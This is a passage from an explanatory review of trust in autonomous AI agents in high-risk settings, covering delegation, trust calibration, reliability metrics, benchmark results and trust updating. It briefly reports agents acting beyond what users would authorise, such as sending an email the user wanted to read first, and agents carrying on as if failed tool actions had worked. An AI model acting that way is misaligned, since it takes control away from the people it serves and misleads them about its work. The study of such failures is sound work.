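# Trust in Autonomous AI in High-Risk Settings: What Reliability and Transparency Each Contribute

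## What trust in an autonomous system means

Trust in an autonomous system is a person's willingness to depend on a machine or program that acts on its own and could harm them if it fails. Researchers have been interested in how people work with machines since the 1960s. According to Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, much of the early work concerned military equipment and aircraft because those fields had the automation to study. Self-driving cars later became the largest topic, and the newest is the software agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. Trust matters most in high-risk settings, where a single wrong action can cause death, injury, large loss or an irreversible change.

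Suppose a medical officer orders an unmanned ground vehicle to carry blood to a field clinic eight kilometres away and lets the vehicle choose the route. She has other work to do, like the operators Miller describes in *Delegation Architectures*, who may be exploring a building, keeping up radio contact or avoiding fire while operating such vehicles. The officer has delegated the task, meaning she has handed over the job and some authority over how to do it. She is also relying on the vehicle. Reliance is what a user does with a system, and it covers delegating to it, accepting its output, checking it and overriding it.

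Twenty minutes later the vehicle leaves the road. The officer expected it to stay there, so this is a deviation, a departure from the behaviour a user expected or was promised. It is a justified departure if the bridge ahead has collapsed, and an error if the vehicle's software has mistaken a shadow for a crater. The two look the same from her desk. The vehicle's transparency is how far she can find out what it is doing, why, and what should happen next. A message reading "bridge impassable, taking the ford" would be an explanation, a statement of the reasons for one action. If the vehicle's own AI writes that message, it is also a self-report, and it could be false even if the action log, the record of positions and commands that the surrounding software keeps, is accurate.

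### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most researchers start with a definition from management theory that concerns trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. The first party is willing because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. This definition fits the officer, who has something to lose, expects a particular result, and does not control the system.

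Trusting a system takes more than being able to predict what it will do. A vehicle that tips its load into the first stream it meets every time is predictable, but nobody would use it to deliver blood. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees keep quiet because they can predict how the boss will react.

It is less clear whether the definition fits machines. Mayer and colleagues wrote it for parties that seem to act with volition. In their view, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. An unmanned vehicle falls somewhere between the weather and an employee. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, address this by applying the term "agent" to any person or automated system that actively works on the environment on someone's behalf.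 They define trust as the attitude that such an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, while Lee and See define it as an attitude. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They argue that researchers who define trust as an intention or a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of workload or the operator's self-confidence. Mayer and colleagues place trust one step closer to behaviour, but they also separate being willing to take a risk from taking it. Both definitions therefore distinguish trust from behaviour, which is the distinction that matters for measurement. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) still builds on both for programs that write and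 change code.

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the vehicle that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Mayer and colleagues name three such qualities in people: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). They discuss these mostly as the trusting party perceives them, but an officer can perceive them wrongly, so the actual qualities need a separate name. Ability also varies by task, so on their account the question "Do you trust them?" can't be answered without specifying the task.

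In Mayer and colleagues' model, people weigh their trust against the risk they see, and rely on the other party if the trust is greater. The officer might therefore send bandages with a vehicle but never the last of the blood, even though she trusts it equally in both cases. Work on decision aids compares trust with self-confidence instead. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that people are more likely to rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Practical constraints can also prevent reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

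### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of them. Their review opens with accidents involving overtrust. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The harm from undertrust is usually less visible. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

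A fixed level of trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong for the conditions on any given day. Suppose the vehicle delivers 95 of every 100 loads in dry weather and 60 of every 100 in rain, and five days in seven are dry. Its overall rate is 85 in 100. An officer who trusts it to that degree will hold back loads she should send on dry days and send loads she should hold back on wet days. Her trust lacks two properties that Lee and See define. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions of the system (functional specificity) or changes over time and circumstance (temporal specificity). The officer's trust has low temporal specificity because it doesn't change with the weather.

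Automation bias is the tendency to favour what an automated system suggests and to disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. It can lead people to follow wrong output, as when an officer approves a route over a bridge although a patrol has just radioed that the bridge is down. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when an operator doesn't notice that a vehicle has been stuck in mud for an hour because no warning light came on. Such mistakes can result from overtrust, but also from heavy workload or the wish to save effort, so people can show automation bias even towards a system they have a low opinion of.

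### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See give three bases for trust in automation, a scheme they credit to a 1992 study by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past. The officer may know, for example, that the vehicle completed its last forty trips. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. She may know that the vehicle finds the road by following the painted edge lines. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the present use falls within what they intended. She may know that the vehicle was designed for flat desert, which should worry her if the clinic is in the hills.

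Reliability mainly concerns performance. It is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does its task, which differs from its average success rate. Transparency mainly concerns process, since it lets a user see how the system works and why it took a given step. Lee and See group these ideas similarly, placing reliability and predictability under performance, and openness and understandability under process.

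The match is only approximate, because people infer one basis from another. The officer can infer from forty good trips that the vehicle's method is sound. Knowing the method also lets her predict results she has never observed. If the vehicle follows painted lines, for example, it will have trouble in snow. Lee and See write that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. If the officer knows only the vehicle's record, the first failure takes away her only reason to trust it.

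Purpose doesn't fit neatly under either reliability or transparency. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that an agent can be competent and still serve somebody else's ends. Its provider may have tuned it for engagement or commercial gain, and a perfect record of completed tasks would not reveal that. The worry is small for a military vehicle under the officer's own command but larger for a shopping agent.

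### Acting instead of advising

Automation can do four things for a person: gather information, analyse it, recommend a decision, and carry the decision out. Ingram takes this division from Parasuraman and colleagues (2000). A system that only advises stops at the recommendation. If the vehicle's software had only proposed crossing at the ford, the officer could have looked at the map, remembered that the river rises at noon, and refused, losing a few seconds. Because she delegated the trip, she may not learn about the ford until the vehicle is already in it.

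The user's judgement changes in content as well as in timing. With advice, the user asks whether the output is correct. When an agent acts, the user must also ask whether it should have taken the action at all, as Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observe in *Assistant or Actor?*. They use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user regrets that the agent went beyond what the user would have authorised, even though its output contained no mistake. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, an agent that sends a well-written email its user wanted to read first has shown plenty of ability but little integrity. Pilots had a similar experience long before software agents existed, when cockpit automation surprised and confused them by doing something correct but unexpected.

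Wheeler and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented user, Maya. She approves with a tap when her agent has drafted a reply to her landlord and rebooked a flight, but she hesitates when it offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication. They also note that most research on trust has studied settings where a person decides and the AI advises. Applying those findings to agents requires care, because a person who accepts a recommendation has at least had the chance to read it, whereas a person who delegates a task accepts actions that nobody has yet chosen.

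It is not always clear when a user has delegated a decision. *Belief Updating and Delegation* counts a user who leaves an AI's answer unrevised as having delegated, because decision authority has passed to the system. Someone who approves every proposal unread is in much the same position, whatever the procedure is called.

### Delegation by single action, by rule and by goal

The officer could have kept more control. At one extreme, the vehicle would propose each turn and wait for her consent. This would keep the final decision with her, but it would use up the attention that delegation was supposed to free. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a looser form in which the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults only on failures, high-risk states or conditions the user has set beforehand. The paper lists keeping such users from drifting into meaningless approvals as an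 open problem.

Delegation by rule settles classes of action in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the idea a formal shape, the "delegation envelope", which is the set of actions $a$ that pass four tests:

$$D = \{a : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}$$

The tests are semantic (roughly, whether the action fits what the instruction meant), evidentiary (whether the evidence supports it), procedural and institutional. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate to a person or abstain outside it. Often nobody can be certain that an action passes, so a second version uses probabilities. The confidence it requires never falls as the possible harm grows. Under such a rule, the vehicle could take a dry detour on modest evidence but would need much better evidence to enter a river.

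In delegation by goal, the officer names the clinic and lets the system decide the rest. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) places this at the fourth of five levels of allowed autonomy. At that level, people no longer supervise execution and rely on goals and constraints set in advance, even when actions may be irreversible. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay at the first three levels.

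Real instructions mix these forms. Miller divides them into five types and attaches a duty to each, here with the blood delivery as the example:

| Instruction | What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot | "Get the blood to the clinic." |
| A plan | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot | "Take the main road and cross the bridge." |
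| Things to avoid | Avoid them if possible, report if not | "Stay out of the valley." |
| Things to achieve | Achieve them if possible, report if not | "Pass the checkpoint on the way." |
| A policy | Produce the best result under the stated priorities | "Cold storage matters more than speed." |

An autonomous system's duties determine what counts as an error. Suppose an officer sends a vehicle across a river where the bridge is down but the ford is safe. If she ordered it to follow a plan that uses the bridge, it should stop and report, but if she gave it only the goal of getting across, it should use the ford, and stopping would be an error. She cannot judge whether the vehicle failed until she has settled which kind of order she gave.

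No order covers everything, either. The officer who said "by whatever route you judge best" presumably did not mean to allow a route through the clinic's vegetable garden, but never said so. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, remarks that a football captain need not tell the team to leave their guns at home, because players share rules and conventions that go far beyond the play. He calls this shared background a "backplane". Machines have only part of it, and the broader the delegation, the more depends on it.

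Writers on delegation disagree about who is responsible for the result. In Miller's earlier account, the supervisor keeps overall responsibility, whereas *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists responsibility and accountability among the things that delegation transfers. Miller's account seems safer for high-risk settings, because a vehicle cannot be held accountable for lost blood as a junior officer could.

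### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In one common form, users rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. The version printed in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) includes "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale for current AI applications and developed a three-item version short enough to repeat during a task. These scores measure user confidence, meaning trust as users report it.

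Researchers can instead observe whether people delegate to a system, how often they check it, and when they take over. Mayer and colleagues insist that risk-taking be measured by actual behaviour, and they count monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking a risk. They concede that trust itself is the hardest part of their model to measure. Because trust is a willingness, researchers cannot infer it from behaviour alone and have to ask people about it.

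Questionnaires and observed behaviour can give different measures of trust, as *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes, citing earlier studies. One reason is that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) quotes a student who says AI is the only option when they are stuck at two in the morning. Similarly, the officer might rate the vehicle 3 out of 7 and send it anyway because she has no driver. A colleague might rate it 6 and still watch the camera feed for the whole trip because the cargo is irreplaceable. Results can also differ because a questionnaire measures a general impression of the system, while behaviour depends on the particular case.

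Neither number shows whether the trust is calibrated, because a rating of 6 is too high for one vehicle and too low for another. To judge the officer's trust, a researcher also needs a measurement of the vehicle's performance. *Beyond AI Literacy* similarly argues that good judgement depends on whether trust changes with evidence of the system's performance and whether the user's action suits the risk of the task.

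## How reliability is defined and measured

Whether the officer trusts her vehicle too much or too little depends on how reliable it is. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, describes the conditions it covers, and includes evidence. "The vehicle is 95% reliable" does none of this. The figure may count all the loads that arrived or only those that arrived cold, and every trip may have been in dry weather.

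Reliability is harder to define and measure for software agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) point out that an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. An agent may also encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so nobody can list in advance the demands it will face, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers therefore propose twelve measures of behaviour, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, instead of trying to calculate a probability of failure-free operation.

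### Standards from aviation and nuclear power

Rabanser and colleagues took the four groups from industries where failures can kill people. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors. Robustness means performance falls gradually when conditions worsen, so aviation regulators require sensor tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.

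Predictability concerns whether people can foresee failures. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate a probability for each. Many safety systems also have a "safe mode", a reduced form of operation for when uncertainty is too great. Safety, in the narrow sense Rabanser and colleagues use, is how bad failures are when they happen. Aviation authorities grade failures from minor to catastrophic and tolerate the worst ones least. Their target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours.

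Language models, the programs inside most software agents, would fail the requirement of determinism. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into each output, to zero wherever the provider allowed. The agents' behaviour still varied from run to run, which the team attributes to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changes in server load. The team calls the twelve measures a first step towards the kind of certification used in aviation.

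### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose agents A and B each handle ten kinds of delivery. A always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, while B succeeds 90% of the time on every kind. Both have a success rate of 90%. Once the officer knows which kind A fails on, she can assign those deliveries to a driver and leave the rest to the agent. She can't do this with B, because any of its deliveries might fail.

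The measure that Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency separates the two:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2s_1 - 1)^2 + (2s_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2s_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

$T$ is the number of tasks, $s_1$ is the share of runs of the first task that succeeded, $s_2$ is the share for the second, and so on. Each squared term is 1 when every run of a task ends the same way and 0 when half succeed and half fail. For A, the nine tasks it always completes each give $(2 \times 1 - 1)^2 = 1$ and the one it always fails gives $(2 \times 0 - 1)^2 = 1$, so the average is 1. For B, every task gives $(2 \times 0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.64$.

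The difference matters most to someone who needs success every time. If each agent runs each task five times, A succeeds on all five runs for 90% of tasks, while B has about a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of doing so on any given task. If one success in five is enough, B does better, since it will almost certainly manage that on every task while A stays at 90%. Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts and pass^k for the chance that all $k$ succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the best one, but not the officer, who can't send the same blood five times.

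Outcome consistency counts steady failure as consistency, so an agent that fails every run scores a perfect 1, and the score means little without the success rate. It also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs, because a few runs can all turn out the same by luck. With $K$ runs per task, the expected score exceeds the true one by $4p(1-p)/K$, where $p$ is the agent's real chance of success. With five runs, B would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent with a 50% chance of success would average 0.2 instead of 0.

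Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar actions from run to run, whether it takes them in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that gets the same result every time may still be hard to audit if it takes different steps each time.

### Robustness and predictability

The researchers measure robustness by dividing the agent's success rate under a disturbance by its success rate in normal conditions, capping the result at 1. If a vehicle completes 90 of 100 deliveries with the original orders and 81 with reworded ones, its robustness to wording is 0.9. They test three kinds of disturbance: technical faults such as timeouts, changes in the environment such as renamed data fields, and paraphrased instructions. An agent that rarely succeeds can still score well, because the ratio compares it only with its own normal performance.

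Predictability depends on the confidence that the agent itself reports. One measure is calibration, which here concerns the agent's confidence and not the user's trust. The researchers sort tasks into bins by reported confidence and compare confidence with results in each bin:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\rvert$$

$N$ is the number of tasks, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of those that succeeded, and $\bar{c}_b$ is the agent's average confidence in them. If an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 55%, the gap is 0.35 and its calibration is 0.65.

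Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures:

$$P_{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{succ}}\,n_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j]$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if task $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $c_i$ is the agent's confidence in task $i$, and $n_{\text{succ}}$ and $n_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of successes and failures. The term $\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j]$ equals 1 when the agent was more confident about success $i$ than failure $j$, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore gives the share of all success-failure pairs that the agent ranked correctly. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

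An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on every delivery and completes 90% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the officer decide which deliveries to check. Another agent might report 60% whenever it succeeds and 50% whenever it fails. Its percentages are wrong, but the officer could catch every failure by checking the deliveries below 55%. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two qualities in the Brier score, 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

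Each agent was asked how confident it was after it had finished the task. That can help a user decide whether to check a completed report, but it comes too late for an officer deciding whether a vehicle should enter a river.

### The safety score

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the breaches are:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

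$S_{\text{comp}}$ (compliance) is the share of tasks without any violation. $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation, where each task's severity is that of its worst violation (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high). For example, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.4 for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, in simulated customer service. The violation rate is therefore 0.064 and the average severity 0.6, so the safety score is $1 - 0.064 \times 0.6$, or about 0.96.

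Rabanser and colleagues keep this safety score out of their overall reliability figure, because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But the safety score is itself an average, and it would rate that agent at 0.99, higher than GPT-5.5. The weighting also obscures severe violations, since the worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. For high-risk settings, the number and nature of severe violations are more useful than the score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping all such measures separate and setting a minimum for them before testing starts. The minimum should depend on how much harm a wrong action would cause.

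### What fifteen models scored

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings for a simulated customer. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

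Each agent ran every task five times under identical conditions. The team also wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They changed the format of the data and tools and injected faults with a probability of 0.2. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether agents had broken rules and how badly.

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only slightly over 24 months, while success rates rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The table compares three of the models on the airline tasks, using the GPT-5.5 page and Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

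| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

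Calibration and compliance improved a great deal between the oldest and newest of these models, but outcome consistency hardly changed. A high robustness score can mean little by itself, since Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 while failing four out of five tasks.

Consistency was also low on GAIA. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists outcome consistency between 0.58 and 0.84. The agents at 0.84 include one that answered 79.2% of the questions correctly and one that answered only 12.9% correctly, which was consistent mainly because it kept failing. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly, with an outcome consistency of only 0.60. Discrimination varied between agents and was lowest, at 0.57, for the agent with the highest success rate, so that agent's confidence was little better than chance as a guide to which of its answers were wrong.

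Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and don't always use the same one. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Most handled technical faults well, but many still had trouble when a request was rephrased.

The result for faults probably looks better than it should. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success respectively. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent, rather than 20%.

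How small the overall gains were is also debatable. In the table, the success rate rises by 59 percentage points and overall reliability by only 0.19, but reliability started at 0.70 and had less room to grow. The gap to a perfect score shrank by almost two thirds for reliability and about three quarters for success, so reliability lagged only modestly. However, this comparison uses two hand-picked ends of the range, and the GAIA results support the team's conclusion better.

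The team lists several limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one "scaffold", the surrounding program that gives a model its tools. The model that judged violations can make mistakes, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. There are also so few airline tasks that if one goes from five identical outcomes to a three–two split, outcome consistency falls by about 0.04, more than the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

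### Results on newer models

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement because no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, a claim that later tests support. The strongest objection they consider is that an agent that always succeeds is bound to be consistent, and they accept that this would make separate measurement unnecessary for a perfect agent.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program then checked the company's records for wrong, missing or extra changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of runs, and Kimi-K3, a model that anyone can download, succeeded on 57.4%. They are nearly equal by this usual measure, but GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. The standard errors that Li and colleagues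 report imply an outcome consistency of about 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.51 for Kimi-K3, which succeeded on all 20 runs for only 17.6% of the tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate in the test, 66.5%, and succeeded on every run for 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% on every attempt. Averages also hid differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, completed 69% of retail runs but 8% of car insurance runs, so its overall score would mislead both retailers and insurers.

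Other tests from late 2026 point the same way:

- *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents partial credit for work on unfamiliar software. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 9. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra.
- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 87 tasks five times. Of the 24 that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time.
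- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many combinations of models and settings on four tasks. In 42% of cases, the same combination finished the task on some runs and not on others. Pooled outcome consistency was 0.86, falling to 0.73 on the least consistent task.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* also shows that a stable average can hide inconsistent performance on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score between benchmark runs, varying by about 0.4 points, but it was the least consistent model tested within single tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The overall score stayed steady because good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others. A company that gives an agent thousands of small jobs might accept this variation, but a person who delegates one important job depends on the result of a single run.

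### Small error rates over long tasks

Agents now take on jobs with dozens or hundreds of steps, where even a small error rate per step can make failure likely. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and any error ruins the job, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, this is about 0.37. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, the agent could make only about one error in every 950 steps.

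The calculation assumes that errors are never fixed. If the agent notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate per step falls to 0.1% and its chance of finishing rises from 37% to about 90%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, and current agents often can't do it. In Li and colleagues' test, problems with tool use caused about 80% of failed runs. In those runs, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked.

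It also assumes that errors are independent, which they seldom are. If Kimi-K3 had the same 57.4% chance of success on every run of every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 67,000. It did so on more than one in six, because its failures cluster on hard tasks. Such clustering makes an error-free run more likely than the simple formula suggests. Dependence can also have the opposite effect, when an early mistake, such as opening the wrong customer's file, spoils every later step. Rabanser and colleagues cite Bing Chat, which became erratic in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. They leave open how fast errors grow with the length of a task, so 0.37 is best taken as an illustration, not a forecast for any particular agent.

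### How many clean trials it takes

The officer's vehicle has completed forty trips without a failure. That record says less than it seems to, because a vehicle that fails on one trip in twenty would still complete forty in a row about 13% of the time. (Whether she draws the right conclusion from the record is a separate matter, which depends on how people learn from experience.)

The "rule of three" gives a quick limit. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at the usual 95% level:

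$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Forty trips without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the army would need about 30,000 trips without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them failed.

The rule also applies to the agent tests, although the approximation is rough for very small $n$. The exact formula shows that an agent that succeeds in five out of five runs of a task could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, and one that succeeds in 20 out of 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14%. A perfect pass^20 score is therefore good evidence that an agent is not erratic, but very weak evidence that it is safe enough to leave unsupervised with something irreplaceable.

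For aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. No manufacturer can test for that long, so certification also has to depend on how rigorously the manufacturer designs and checks the system. The standards require more rigour for worse hazards.

Having a second agent check the first can achieve very low error rates with fewer test trials, but only if the two agents fail independently. If each misses one error in 100, multiplying their miss rates gives one in 10,000, and testing each agent would take hundreds of trials instead of tens of thousands. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence.

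Repeating the same few tests has a similar problem. A tester who ran agent A 30,000 times on the nine deliveries it can do would see no failures and learn nothing about the tenth. The rule of three applies only to the conditions that were tested, so the mix of tasks in a test has to resemble the mix in use.

### Changing conditions and updated models

Even 30,000 suitable trials would not establish an agent's reliability permanently. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability stays valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially the same. After a change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the documents that an agent consults, the affected parts need new tests. A company that runs 1,000 jobs a month through its agent would need two and a half years to collect 30,000 clean ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 little more than four months after GPT-5.2. At that pace,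 the company would have changed models several times before it had enough evidence about the first.

Developers can reuse some earlier evidence if they know that a change does not affect the relevant behaviour. This is hard to know with language models, since even a small edit to an agent's instructions can alter what it does. It is harder still with agents that learn during use, because they change without anyone releasing an update. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each lasting change such an agent makes to itself like a repair to a machine, which engineers log and then follow with new tests.

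Records from actual use can fill part of the gap, provided they include exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Ten failures in a hundred jobs is a far worse record than ten in a million, but news reports of agents going wrong rarely give the number of jobs. California's records of self-driving cars do include exposure. Companies testing there report miles driven and each "disengagement", a moment when the car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements recorded by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

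Pan and colleagues tested whether disengagements per mile fell over time. For Waymo, a standard calculation that treats events as independent gave a slight downward trend, with a slope of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend could no longer be distinguished from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction, and Zoox showed none with or without it.

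## How users form and lose trust from a system's track record

Forty trips without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, but few users would work that out. The officer more likely starts with a general impression of unmanned vehicles, raises her opinion a little after each delivery, and lowers it sharply the first time a load goes missing. Psychologists have tracked this process by asking people to rate their trust after every trial of an experiment. Most of these experiments used advisory systems, so they are better evidence of how trust rises and falls than of how strongly people would react to a vehicle or agent that acts by itself.

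### Trust before any experience

People have some level of trust in a system before they see it work. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, surveyed 75 adults on their general tendency to trust machines, then gave them an automated adviser for 40 trials of a memory test. Both this tendency and the adviser's reliability predicted how much participants trusted the adviser at the end. Some people expect machines to be nearly flawless, and earlier research suggests that they lose more trust than others when a machine fails.

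Information from other people also affects trust. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people whether they would hand over driving tasks in a city, a hospital and a warehouse or do them manually. The agent's stated reliability seemed to strongly influence their trust, and the risk and the setting also affected what they delegated. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of teams of people and robots, combines a user's own experience with the trust a colleague reports. It assumes that colleagues report honestly, but a colleague who chose the vehicle may not.

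Users' initial trust in chatbots can be high. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people relied heavily on AI advice from the first conversations and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. In one experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

### A model of updating

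Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones. Predicted trust is the good share of the total:

$$\hat{t} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The model represents trust as a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This is a spread of probabilities between 0 and 1 that narrows as experience accumulates, and $\hat{t}$ is its average. The starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent what the user believed beforehand. Each success adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$.

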